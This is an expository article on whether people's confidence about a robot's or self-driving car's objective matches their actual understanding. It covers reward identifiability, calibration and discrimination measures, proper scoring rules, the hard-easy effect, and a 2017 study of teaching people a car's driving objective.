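# How well people's confidence matches their understanding of what a robot or agent wants

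## What it means to be sure, and right, about a robot's objective

People who share a road, a kitchen or a factory floor with a robot form a view of what it is trying to achieve, and they use that view to predict its next move. Their confidence in that view varies. Researchers in human-robot interaction have learned a good deal about how people form these views and how to improve them. There is much less direct evidence on whether a person's confidence indicates how accurate their view is.

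A passenger in a self-driving car watches it speed up to merge into the right-hand lane ahead of another vehicle. A few minutes later the car has to merge again, but this time the other vehicle is closer and faster. The car could go ahead again or brake and merge behind, and the passenger would bet money that it will go ahead. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) opens with a similar case. A passenger who does not know that the car is programmed to value safety far more than efficiency will not expect it to brake suddenly, and may be frightened when it does.

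### The objective, and how people guess at it

The passenger doesn't know the car's objective, or reward function, which is the quantity the car acts to maximise. Saying that a robot "wants" something is shorthand for this and doesn't imply that robots have desires. Engineers often build the objective as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a stretch of driving, such as time saved or closeness to other vehicles. The car takes the path with the highest total. The simulated car of Huang and colleagues had five features: distance to the other car, acceleration, change from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. Weighted sums are still commonly used. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn objectives from people, assumes one with features that a designer writes by hand, a system learns, or a language model proposes from a description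 of the task.

Huang and colleagues ask only that a passenger understand the car's trade-offs qualitatively, well enough to anticipate how it will behave in traffic it has not met before. This understanding is the passenger's mental model of the car, and it does not require being able to write down the sum that defines the car's objective.

People build such models by reasoning backwards from actions to goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) give the example of a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. Perhaps she changed her mind about where she was going, or perhaps she had just posted a letter and was off to her next errand. They propose that onlookers infer people's goals by assuming that people choose efficient means to reach them. The onlooker starts with a sense of how plausible each goal is, works out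 what an efficient agent with that goal would do, and shifts belief towards the goals that fit what the agent did. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used to make this precise, each step carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal (1 for a straight move, the square root of 2 for a diagonal one), and the agent usually, but not always, takes the route with the lower total penalty.

*The Naïve Utility Calculus*, a review of related work in psychology, extends the idea. From a young age, people assume that others weigh expected rewards against expected costs, and they use this assumption to infer preferences and even character. The passenger can therefore easily go from seeing one merge to thinking "this is a pushy car". People make such inferences with very little prompting. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants of six to twelve months expected moving two-dimensional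 shapes to take efficient routes to a goal, and others in which adults saw mental states in animated shapes even when told not to. Their own three experiments compared people's judgments with the predictions of their models, so they provide evidence about how people infer goals, but not about whether the surer people were more often right.

Baker and colleagues also describe working backwards from behaviour to a goal as an ill-posed problem, meaning that the behaviour alone does not determine the answer and the onlooker has to supply a lot of prior knowledge. Yet the inference feels effortless, so the confidence that comes with it deserves a little suspicion.

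### Why one merge fits several objectives

An example with invented numbers shows how little the passenger has learned. Suppose the car's objective has two features. Seconds saved add to a path's score with a weight of 1, and closeness to the other vehicle subtracts from it with a weight the passenger does not know. Merging behind saves no time and involves no closeness, so it always scores zero. In the merge the passenger saw, going ahead saved 4 seconds at a closeness of 1. In the next merge, going ahead would again save 4 seconds, but at a closeness of 3.

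| Weight on closeness | The merge the passenger saw | The next merge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ahead scores 3.5: goes ahead | ahead scores 2.5: goes ahead |
| 2 | ahead scores 2: goes ahead | ahead scores −2: goes behind |
| 3 | ahead scores 1: goes ahead | ahead scores −5: goes behind |
| 5 | ahead scores −1: goes behind | ahead scores −11: goes behind |

The passenger's observations rule out only the last row. A pushy car (0.5) and a fairly cautious car that had plenty of room (2 or 3) both fit the evidence perfectly. If the true value is 2, the passenger's mental model accounts for everything so far but fails at the next junction.

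If 0.5 and 2 seemed equally likely to the passenger before the ride, the merge may or may not change that, depending on how the car chooses. A car that always takes the best-scoring path goes ahead in either case, so the passenger should stay at fifty-fifty. The merge is slightly informative if the car chooses with a little noise, as the agents in the maze models do, and takes the better option more reliably when the gap in scores is large. On a standard setting of that noise, the pushy car goes ahead about 97% of the time and the cautious one about 88%, which justifies raising the passenger's confidence that the car is pushy from 50% to roughly 52%. If the passenger ends the ride 90% sure that it is pushy, nearly all of that certainty came from something other than the merge.

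The ambiguity grows if the objective has a third feature, such as a penalty for closeness to cyclists. There were no cyclists on the road, so this feature contributed zero to every option, and any weight on it fits what the passenger saw. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in plain motorway driving. Huang and colleagues point out that a car with no other traffic nearby will hold its lane at the speed limit regardless of how it trades efficiency against distance from other cars.

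Computer scientists met this ambiguity when they tried to get machines to infer objectives from behaviour, a task they call inverse reinforcement learning. One of its founding papers, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, sets out to characterise all the reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal, and treats the size of that set as a central difficulty. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many reward functions may fit. A trivial example is an objective that gives every action the same reward, which makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever the observer saw. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch add that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, so watching the car in the same traffic for another month would not resolve the ambiguity.

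Seeing the car in different traffic might help a passenger work out its objective. For agents whose choices contain some randomness, Cao and colleagues resolve ambiguity about the reward by using demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) likewise reports that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity. The passenger can therefore learn more from one close merge next to a fast vehicle than from any number of easy ones.

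Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every weight in the car's objective doesn't change how it drives. Neither does potential shaping, a change to the reward that, roughly, adds a bonus for reaching a situation and subtracts it on leaving. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore argues that an observer often doesn't need the unique true objective, since all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. But they may lead to different outcomes in another application. Weights of 2 and 3 produce the same behavior for both merges in the table, but would produce different behavior for a merge with a closeness of 1.5.

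A robot's immediate goal is also distinct from its objective. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes legibility (whether motion reveals the robot's goal) from predictability (whether someone who knows the task and the surroundings can anticipate the motion). A car that indicates and drifts right is legible. Its passenger can be certain, and right, that it is heading for the right-hand lane without knowing what it will give up to get there.

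### What counts as right

Checking whether the passenger is right requires a test, and the choice of test determines what "right" means. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, an MIT doctoral thesis, Sanneman (2023) proposed four metrics of how closely a person's reward function matches an agent's and validated them in an experiment with people. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many measurements, found two components. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's. Policy alignment is how similar their behavior is for a given reward function.

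A tester can ask a passenger which features a self-driving car takes into account. Each feature is either part of the car's objective or not, so the tester can compare the passenger's confidence with a definite right answer. But a passenger can be sure that the car considers "time" and "closeness", and be right, without knowing anything about the trade-off between them. The tester can ask for the weights instead, but hardly anyone will get the ratios exactly right, so "I'm 80% sure" means nothing until the tester decides how near is near enough. Asking only which feature matters more avoids this problem but loses most of the detail. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), which applied a suite of such assessments to people, found that understanding fell and workload rose as the number of features increased.

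To test whether a passenger can predict the car's behaviour, the tester can show several trajectories and ask which one the car would take. Only one answer is right, but a passenger who guesses will pick it half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four, and similar options make the question harder. The same passenger, with the same mental model and the same habit of saying "70% sure", could therefore look overconfident on a hard set of options and underconfident on an easy one. Alternatively, the tester can offer no options and ask the passenger to describe or draw what the car will do. This comes closest to what a passenger needs in real life, but it also requires some planning. A person may know the weights exactly and still give the wrong answer because they misjudge the speed of the other vehicle.

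The same person can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In the table's example, if the true weight is 2 and the passenger believes it is 3, the passenger predicts both merges correctly but overestimates the weight by 50%. If they were 90% sure of each answer, their confidence was well placed for the merges and badly misplaced for the weight. A finding that people are "overconfident about what the robot wants" is therefore incomplete unless the test is specified.

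Understanding a robot's objective is different from predicting whether it will succeed. A passenger who predicts that a car will head for the gap ahead has understood its objective, even if the car fails to reach the gap. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), people predicted whether a robot would succeed, and those who saw an estimated success rate for the task were right 61.9% of the time. That figure reflects how well they judged the robot's capability, not its objective. The researchers also coded both "agree" and "strongly agree" as a prediction of success, so the figure does not separate the surer answers from the less sure ones.

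### Confidence, felt understanding and trust

Questionnaires about robots include several kinds of ratings that sound like confidence. Here, a confidence rating means how sure a person is of a particular answer, such as being 90% sure that the car will merge ahead. Because that answer can be right or wrong, the person's confidence can prove justified or not. Huang and colleagues collected similar ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, alongside people's choices between trajectories.

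Felt understanding is vaguer because it isn't tied to a specific prediction. *CoRI* (2025), a study of a robot that tells people how it is about to move around their bodies, had 16 participants complete 18 trials each and rate statements such as "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action" and "I understood what the robot was going to do." Rating these statements doesn't require a prediction, so the ratings can't be checked for accuracy. Someone whose every prediction would be wrong could still give high ratings. The feeling may be worth measuring anyway, since feeling lost next to a moving robot arm is unpleasant.

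Trust is even more distinct from confidence about what a robot wants. A passenger may trust the car completely with no idea whether it will go ahead or behind, because they think either will be fine. Another may be sure it will cut in, and distrust it for that reason. Pagliarani and colleagues treat trust as something on the human side that depends on experience, context and perceived reliability, and they stress that people's ratings of trust can differ from how they act. In one study they cite, participants carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it less reliable and less trustworthy. The word "calibration" can mislead here, because trust researchers also use it for the match between a person's trust and what the robot can do. Someone who trusts a robot equally whether it grasps 60% or 90% of objects is poorly calibrated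 in that sense, which is a different problem from not knowing what the car will do.

A person's confidence in their answers is calibrated when it matches the share of those answers that are right. For example, a calibrated passenger is right on four in five of the answers they give at 80% confidence. A person is overconfident when their average confidence exceeds the share of their answers that are right. Judging this takes many answers, because even a calibrated person is wrong on one in ten of the answers they give at 90% confidence. Discrimination is the degree to which a person is more confident when right than when wrong.

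Confidence ratings can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers, or the reverse. A passenger who says "60%" to every question and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings are useless for deciding which answers to double-check. Another passenger says 95% when right and 85% when wrong, and is right half the time. This passenger is overconfident by 40 percentage points, but anyone who knew the pattern could pick out every mistake.

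### What goes wrong when the two come apart

A passenger who is wrong about a car's objective will watch the road or ask questions if they are unsure, but has no reason to if they are sure. People who understand a robot better than they think may watch it too closely or leave it switched off, but the harm is mostly wasted effort.

People's confidence matters more when the robot learns its objective from them. *Asking Smarter Questions* deals with teaching that leaves some features underspecified, such as cyclists when the passenger's ride met none. Someone has to notice the gap before they can fill it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study of this step with a real robot arm. In one condition, the robot acted out what it had learned so far and then asked for corrective demonstrations. In another, it named the features it was unsure about. The researchers expected naming the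 features to produce more useful corrections, and they scored each participant by the quality of the objective the robot learned from their demonstrations. That score measures how useful the corrections were, but not how sure participants were that they had seen what needed correcting. Their confidence matters because a person who watches the robot perform and feels certain that it has understood will not offer much of a correction.

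More time with a robot does not necessarily make a user's confidence more accurate. Pagliarani and colleagues single out the user who has come to trust a robot too much over many routine handovers, because confidence can grow through uneventful use even while the hardware wears. Similarly, after a hundred quiet trips on an empty motorway, the passenger feels well acquainted with the car but has learned almost nothing about what it will do when a fast vehicle is in the lane it needs.

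## How to score confidence against correctness

Suppose two passengers who have ridden in the same self-driving car take a test with ten new situations. For each one, they predict which of four paths the car would take and state how sure they are as a percentage. Both get 6 of the 10 right. Passenger A says 90% every time. Passenger B says 80% on five questions and gets 4 right, then says 40% on the other five and gets 2 right. (With four paths to choose from, 40% is reasonable for a weak hunch.) They get the same score if the tester only counts right answers, but only B's confidence indicates which answers are more likely to be right.

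### Measuring overconfidence and discrimination

Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, describe the simplest measure of overconfidence as also the oldest:

overconfidence = mean confidence − share of answers that are right

User A's overconfidence is 90% − 60%, or 30 percentage points. User B's mean confidence is 60%, halfway between 80% and 40%, so B's overconfidence is zero.

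Since the measure is an average, errors in opposite directions cancel. Someone who says 100% on five questions and 20% on the other five, and gets three right in each group, also has an overconfidence of zero, even though their confidence was 40 points too high in the first group and 40 points too low in the second.

The Brier score avoids this by penalising each answer separately. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to a 1950 paper by Brier, the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". If q is the stated probability, and x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

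penalty = (q − x)²

and the Brier score is the average penalty, so lower is better. User A pays 0.01 for each of six right answers and 0.81 for each of four wrong ones, which averages 0.33. User B's penalties are 0.04 (four times), 0.64 (once), 0.36 (twice) and 0.16 (three times), which average 0.20. A person who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, so User A would have done better by shrugging at every question. The person who said 100% and 20% scores 0.40, worse than either.

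Users A and B score differently because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination with plain accuracy. Someone who gets 6 of 10 right and reports 60% confidence every time scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. User A's score is 0.09 higher because of the 30-point gap between A's confidence and accuracy (0.3² = 0.09). User B's score is 0.04 lower because B sorted the questions into a group with 80% right and a group with 40% right. Each group is 20 points from the average, and 0.2² = 0.04.

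Discrimination also has a measure of its own. Take every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer by the same person, and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence rating:

area = (pairs where the right answer has the higher rating + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

User B has 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones, which can be paired in 24 ways. B rated the right answer 80% and the wrong one 40% in 12 pairs, rated both the same in 10, and rated the wrong answer higher in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the area is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or 0.71. All of User A's pairs are ties, so A's area is 0.5, the same as random ratings would produce on average. An area of 1 means that every right answer got a higher rating than every wrong one.

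| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 30 points | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Area under the curve | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The name comes from the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw it, as in *Measurement of metacognition of emotional dimensions*, researchers treat each confidence level in turn as a cut-off between high and low confidence. They then plot the share of right answers at or above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers at or above it. With a cut-off at 80%, User B has 4 of the 6 right answers and 1 of the 4 wrong answers in the high group. The area under the line through that point is again 0.71.

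Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that response biases distort a seemingly easier measure, the ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness. The area doesn't depend on whether someone generally prefers high or low ratings, which *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes as its main advantage over simpler measures. If User B added 15 points to every confidence rating, the area would stay at 0.71 while B's overconfidence rose from zero to 15 points, so a tester who reported only the area would miss the change.

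### Making honesty the best policy

People who know how they will be scored may adjust the confidence they report. A scoring rule is proper if they do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well on average (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose a passenger believes that an answer has probability p of being right and states q. The penalty they expect is

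p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q equals p. A passenger who is 60% sure expects a penalty of 0.24 if they say 60% and 0.40 if they say 100%.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the distance between q and x, the expected penalty would be p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q. For any p above one half, the line slopes down all the way to q = 1, so the passenger who is 60% sure should claim to be certain. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) uses this as its first example of an improper rule, because the best report jumps from 0 to 1 as p passes one half. Under the straight-line rule, moving from 80% to 90% lowers the penalty by 0.1 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.1 if it is wrong, so the move helps, on average, anyone more likely to be right than wrong. Under the Brier score, the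 same move lowers the penalty by 0.03 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.17 if it is wrong, so it helps, on average, only someone who is more than 85% sure.

The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule. Its penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty for being wrong at 100% confidence is infinite, while the Brier penalty is at most 1. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. For example, suppose two passengers are each right on 9 answers out of 10, but one always says 99% and the other always says 70%. The 99% passenger has the lower average penalty under the Brier score (0.10 against 0.13), but the 70% passenger has the lower one under the logarithmic score with natural logs (0.44 against 0.47). A tester who mostly worries about the rare passenger who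 is certain and wrong has a reason to use the logarithmic score.

### The confidence-weighted score

In 2017, Huang and colleagues scored each answer by adding the participant's 1-to-7 confidence rating if the answer was right and subtracting it if the answer was wrong. They reasoned that "if one is incorrect, it is better to be not confident about it."

That is a fair thing to want, and the score does provide it, since a wrong answer at 7 costs seven times as much as a wrong answer at 1. But the rule is a straight line again. If c is the rating and p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score is

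pc − (1 − p)c = c(2p − 1)

The rule is not proper, because participants can raise their expected score by misreporting their confidence. When p is above one half, 2p − 1 is positive and the expected score rises with c, so the best report is 7. When p is below one half, the best report is 1, and at exactly one half the rating makes no difference. A participant who is 60% sure expects 1.4 points from reporting 7 but only 0.8 from a more candid 4. With four trajectories to choose from, a participant whose best guess has a 40% chance of being right is doing much better than the 25% expected from random guessing, but still maximizes their expected score by reporting 1.

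This may not have distorted anyone's ratings. Huang and colleagues list the score among their measures, not as a payment, and participants who don't know the formula have no reason to adjust their ratings to it. The more serious problem is that a less accurate participant can score higher by reporting more confidence. A participant who gets 4 of 6 right and always reports a confidence of 7 scores 28 − 14 = 14, while one who gets 5 of 6 right and always reports 3 scores 15 − 3 = 12.

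The average score per question splits into parts:

average score = mean rating × (2 × share right − 1) + covariance

The covariance here is between the rating and a variable that is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It reflects discrimination, because it is positive when a person gives higher ratings to right answers than to wrong ones. It is zero for anyone who always gives the same rating. An average of 2 points could come from someone who is right every time and always gives a rating of 2, or from someone who is right two times in three and always gives a rating of 6. If one way of teaching people about a robot produces higher scores than another, the people it taught may know more, or they may just be more confident. A reader needs the accuracy and the ratings separately to tell which.

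Scoring the same answers with a quadratic rule gives a somewhat unclear result, because the ratings must first be converted to probabilities, and this can be done in more than one way. One conversion sets 1 to the guessing rate of 25% and 7 to 100%, with equal steps between them, which makes a 3 equal to 50%. Another sets 1 to 0% and 7 to 100%, which makes a 3 equal to 33%.

| | 4 of 6 right, always says 7 | 5 of 6 right, always says 3 |
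|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted score (higher is better) | 14 | 12 |
| Brier score if 3 means 50% (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Brier score if 3 means 33% (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Under the first conversion, the more accurate participant scores better, which reverses the ranking from Huang and colleagues' score. Under the second, that participant appears so underconfident that the more confident one again scores better.

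The Brier score also has a loophole when people choose the answer they are rating. A participant can pick a path that the car would obviously never take, report 0% confidence, and get a perfect score. A simple fix is to award one point for each right answer and subtract the Brier penalty, so that a right answer at confidence q scores 2q − q² and a wrong one scores −q². Honest reports are still best, because the extra point doesn't depend on q. An honest report has an expected score of p², where p is the probability the participant gives to the answer being right, so participants do best by choosing the path that seems most likely. This score is also confidence-weighted and does what Huang and colleagues wanted, but it is proper. Under either conversion, the participant with 5 of 6 right scores higher (0.58 or 0.44, against 0.33).

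### What a rating scale can and cannot show

The Brier scores in the table differ because it's unclear what probability a rating of 3 stands for. Huang and colleagues' participants rated their confidence in how closely each of the four trajectories matched the car's driving style. Someone could easily take that as a question about resemblance and give two similar trajectories a 6 each. Those ratings can't both mean an 86% chance of being the car's choice, because the two chances would add up to more than 100%.

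A scale like this is good enough for measuring discrimination, since the area depends only on the order of the ratings. User B could have said "fairly sure" instead of 80% and "not very sure" instead of 40%, and the area would still be 0.71. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* computed the area from people's wagers on a 5-point scale.

A rating of "fairly sure" can't be scored for calibration in the strict sense, because it states no percentage to compare with the share of right answers. We can't say whether someone who is right on 70% of their "fairly sure" answers is calibrated until somebody decides what percentage the phrase means. With percentage ratings, the experimenter can decide in advance how people should use the scale. Brenner and colleagues note that calibration studies explicitly instruct people to use it so that 70% of the statements they rate at 70% turn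 out to be true, and that several experiments paid people by that criterion. They add that a client whose lawyer is 99% sure of winning may be justifiably upset to learn that the lawyer is right only 75% of the time when claiming that much certainty.

A verbal scale can still support a rough judgment of overconfidence at its top end. If passengers call their answers "certain" but are right only 55% of the time, it's reasonable to call them overconfident, because "certain" implies being almost always right. But we can't tell by how many points they are overconfident. For ratings in the middle of the scale, we can't make even the rough judgment.

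### Guessing, short tests and pooled answers

The confidence scale has to start at the accuracy people would get by guessing, which depends on the number of options. With two options, someone who thinks their answer has less than a 50% chance of being right should switch to the other one, so researchers normally offer a scale from 50% to 100%. On a test with four options, someone who knows they are guessing would be right 25% of the time but would have to report at least 50% confidence on that scale, making them look at least 25 points overconfident.

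Lucky guesses have the opposite effect, making people look underconfident. Suppose a passenger knows the answer to 2 of 6 questions, guesses the other 4 from four options each, and afterwards says "I got 2 right." On average, they will have got 3. Bad luck doesn't balance this out, because people who know an answer rarely pick a wrong one by accident. *When confidence and competence collide* (2017) suggests that this asymmetry alone could make underconfidence look more common than overconfidence. It also describes a boundary effect, where nobody with a perfect score can be overconfident and nobody with the minimum score can be underconfident.

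Short tests are a bigger problem for research on robots. Huang and colleagues used six test situations. If a perfectly calibrated passenger says 60% on each of six questions, and has a 60% chance of getting each one right, about 18% of the time they will get 2 or fewer right and look at least 27 points overconfident. About 23% of the time they will get 5 or 6 right and look at least 23 points underconfident. The area is also unreliable on short tests. If user B had assigned five 80s and five 40s at random, the area would have been at least 0.71 about one time in four. The area can't be calculated for someone who gets everything right, because there are no wrong answers to pair with the right ones.

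Longer tests help, but a person's discrimination score may still change from one test to the next. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) examined 17 measures of how well people judge their own performance. Most gave nearly the same ranking of people in two halves of the same data, but had poor reliability from one test to a later one. Many also depended strongly on how well people did the task itself. If one group of passengers gets 80% right and another 55%, a difference between their discrimination scores may reflect the difference in accuracy.

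The usual remedy for short tests is to pool everyone's answers, but this can mislead. Suppose one passenger says 90% to all of ten questions and gets 9 right, and another says 50% to all ten and gets 5 right. Neither passenger's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, so each has an area of 0.5. Pool their twenty answers and the area is 0.74. Their confidence does show which of them understands the car better, but it doesn't help either of them decide which of their own predictions to doubt. Pooling can also hide people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. If one passenger says 7 when right and 6 when wrong, and another says 2 when right and 1 when wrong, each has a perfect area of 1. But if each gets half the questions right, the area for their pooled answers is only about 0.75.

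Recruiting more participants doesn't make a study cover more situations. If well over a hundred people all face the same six merges, the study has hundreds of answers about only six merges. If two of those merges happen to be misleading, nearly everyone will look overconfident, and adding another hundred participants will only make the researchers surer of that conclusion.

### The hard-easy effect

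People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In a 1977 study of general-knowledge questions with two options, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the switch happened on sets where people got about 75% of the answers right. Participants in a robot study that uses awkward merges will therefore probably be overconfident just because the questions are hard, regardless of how people understand robots.

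Psychologists disagree about whether the effect reflects a bias in how people think. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that three features of the measurements could produce it without such a bias.

- **Scale ends.** On a scale from 50% to 100%, a person who gets everything right can only be underconfident or spot on, and a person who gets half right can only be overconfident or spot on. Any sloppiness in how people use the scale pushes ratings inwards from the ends.
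- **Linear dependency.** The share of right answers measures how easy the test was, and it is also what the tester subtracts to get overconfidence. Suppose two people both say 75% and both truly have a 75% chance on each question. If luck gives one of them 80% right and the other 70%, the lucky one looks underconfident and the unlucky one overconfident.
- **Regression.** Confidence tracks difficulty only loosely, so when accuracy falls, confidence falls by less.

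Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, turned this into a proof. Let d be the share right on a test and f the mean confidence. The hard-easy effect is a negative covariance, across tests, between d and the overconfidence f − d:

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

If someone's ratings are unrelated to the questions, cov(d, f) is zero, which leaves −var(d), so they show the effect. A perfect judge, who states the exact chance of being right on every question, also shows it, because on a short test luck changes d without changing f, and the covariance is again negative. Merkle modelled people between these extremes as accurate judges who add random error to their ratings. If true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the effect is certain to appear unless the variance of that error reaches about 0.167. Estimates of this variance from real data range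 from 0.015 to 0.03. We therefore can't tell how good a group of passengers' judgment is from the fact that they show the effect.

Brenner and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, had already granted that a negative relation between accuracy and overconfidence is "hardly surprising" on statistical grounds. They objected to the claim that overconfidence is an illusion created by experimenters who pick trick questions. They cited work in which people compared the populations of randomly chosen pairs of American states and were 75% confident but right 68% of the time. They also knew of no evidence that choosing questions at random reduced overconfidence by more than the questions' difficulty would explain.

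Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from questions that experimenters had selected with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined domain, such as all the countries of the world. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points for the selected questions and 1 point for the random ones. Among hard sets matched at 65% accuracy, random sampling halved overconfidence from 10 points to 5.

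They also corrected the subset of random-question results from their own laboratory for scale-end effects and linear dependency. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by about 6 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. Afterwards it fell by 2 points, which was no longer statistically significant. They advise caution about that figure because each correction relies on its own assumptions. The statistical explanation remains popular, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) calls regression to the mean the most parsimonious account of the effect.

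The evidence favours Juslin and colleagues on the hard-easy effect, most of which looks like a product of measurement, but that doesn't mean overconfidence is unreal. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, complained that people who call overconfidence a regression artefact seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain. For a passenger, the useful distinction is whether the overconfidence would recur on a new test. Overconfidence caused by an unlucky set of six questions would disappear, but a passenger who failed to notice that a merge is hard would be overconfident again, which is just as dangerous whether or not anyone calls it a bias. A tester can separate the two by measuring difficulty with half the questions and overconfidence with the other half, as Juslin and colleagues did, following a method devised by Klayman and colleagues.

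The tester also has to decide which situations to include. Brenner and colleagues doubted that anyone could define a representative population of general-knowledge questions, and preferred natural prediction tasks such as weather forecasting. This is easier with robots, because a month of a car's journeys provides a population to sample from. Huang and colleagues instead chose situations in which the car could plausibly behave in several different ways. Their test therefore covers the car's difficult moments, and a passenger whose 80% confidence is accurate on an ordinary commute could look badly overconfident on it.

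## Experiments in which people watch a robot and predict it

In the most direct experiments, people watch a few examples of a robot's behaviour and then predict what it will do in a new situation. Huang and colleagues ran one in 2017 with a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. The car starts in the middle lane and shares the road with one other vehicle. They generated 21,216 situations by varying the other vehicle's starting position and speed, and whether the car has to change lanes. In most of them, the two vehicles never get in each other's way. In the rest, the car has two broad strategies, and the same objective can lead to either one, depending on the traffic. If the car has to merge, it can speed up and go ahead of the other vehicle, or slow down and go behind. If a vehicle is in front of it, it can stay behind or change lanes to pass. If a vehicle is close behind it, it can change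 lanes or speed up.

Huang and colleagues wanted to teach people the car's objective with as few demonstrations as possible, so they wrote a program to choose them. The program relies on a model of a viewer who considers many possible objectives and revises their probabilities after each demonstration:

new probability of an objective ∝ old probability × fit between the objective and the demonstration

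(The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".) The program finds the situation that would most raise the probability the viewer assigns to the true objective, adds it to the list, and repeats this up to ten times.

The program's choices depend on how the viewer judges fit. A perfect reasoner gives a fit of 1 to every objective for which the car's path was the best one available, and 0 to the rest. One demonstration was enough for this viewer, because the program found a situation in which every wrong objective would have led to a slightly different path. Real people can't see differences that small, so Huang and colleagues also tried five models of a more forgiving viewer, who considers an objective plausible if its best path is close to the one they saw. In some models the viewer rules out an objective once the gap between the paths passes a cut-off, while in others the objective becomes less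 probable as the gap grows. Depending on the model, the gap is the physical distance between the paths, the difference in reward, or just whether the paths follow the same strategy.

They recruited 191 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and dropped 30 who afterwards couldn't name the car's two possible goals. The remaining 161 each watched the demonstrations the program had chosen for one of the six models, then took the test, which had six situations with four paths each. Every strategy was the right answer in one situation, and two of the four paths followed each strategy, so a participant who knew that the car would merge behind still had to pick between two ways of doing it.

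No group did very well. The confidence-weighted score can range from −7 to 7, but all the group averages fit on a chart that runs from −2.5 to 1.5. Someone who guesses at random and always reports a confidence of 4 would average −2. The model with a cut-off on physical distance did best. Its viewers scored significantly higher than those who saw the perfect reasoner's single demonstration, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in 40. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because Huang and colleagues picked this model for the comparison after seeing that it had done best.

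### Seeing only one side of the car

The number of demonstrations a group watched had almost no correlation with its average score (0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This evidence is limited because there were only a few groups, and they differed in which demonstrations they saw as well as how many. Still, it suggests that a viewer can watch quite a lot of driving without learning much.

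The mix of strategies people saw mattered more. They tended to do well on a test situation if they had seen the car use the right strategy for it. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than people who had seen neither. For example, when the right answer was that the car would merge behind, viewers who had only seen it merge ahead did worse than viewers who had never seen it merge.

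Huang and colleagues turned this pattern into a count of "helpful" demonstrations. If people had seen the strategy the car used in the test, the count is the number of times they saw it. Otherwise, it is minus the number of times they saw the opposite strategy. For example, if people saw the car merge ahead three times and never behind, the count is 3 when the car merges ahead in the test and −3 when it merges behind. The count had a correlation of 0.83 with the scores.

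A correlation of 0.83 is very high for research on people, but there are two reasons to discount it. Huang and colleagues devised the count after noticing the pattern, so the same data can't serve as an independent test of it. They also correlated group averages rather than individual answers, which removes most of the differences between people, so the count would predict a single passenger's score much less accurately.

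They then ran a new experiment, with 53 people after exclusions, in which the demonstrations covered every strategy. They compared these people with earlier groups and reported a benefit from coverage that fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The F statistic printed next to that p-value, 1.82, would give a p-value of about 0.18, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint. The best group saw demonstrations that covered every strategy and suited the forgiving viewer model. It narrowly beat a group that had watched eight randomly chosen situations (p = 0.049, not corrected for the number of comparisons). Showing people both strategies probably helps, but how much is unclear from this experiment.

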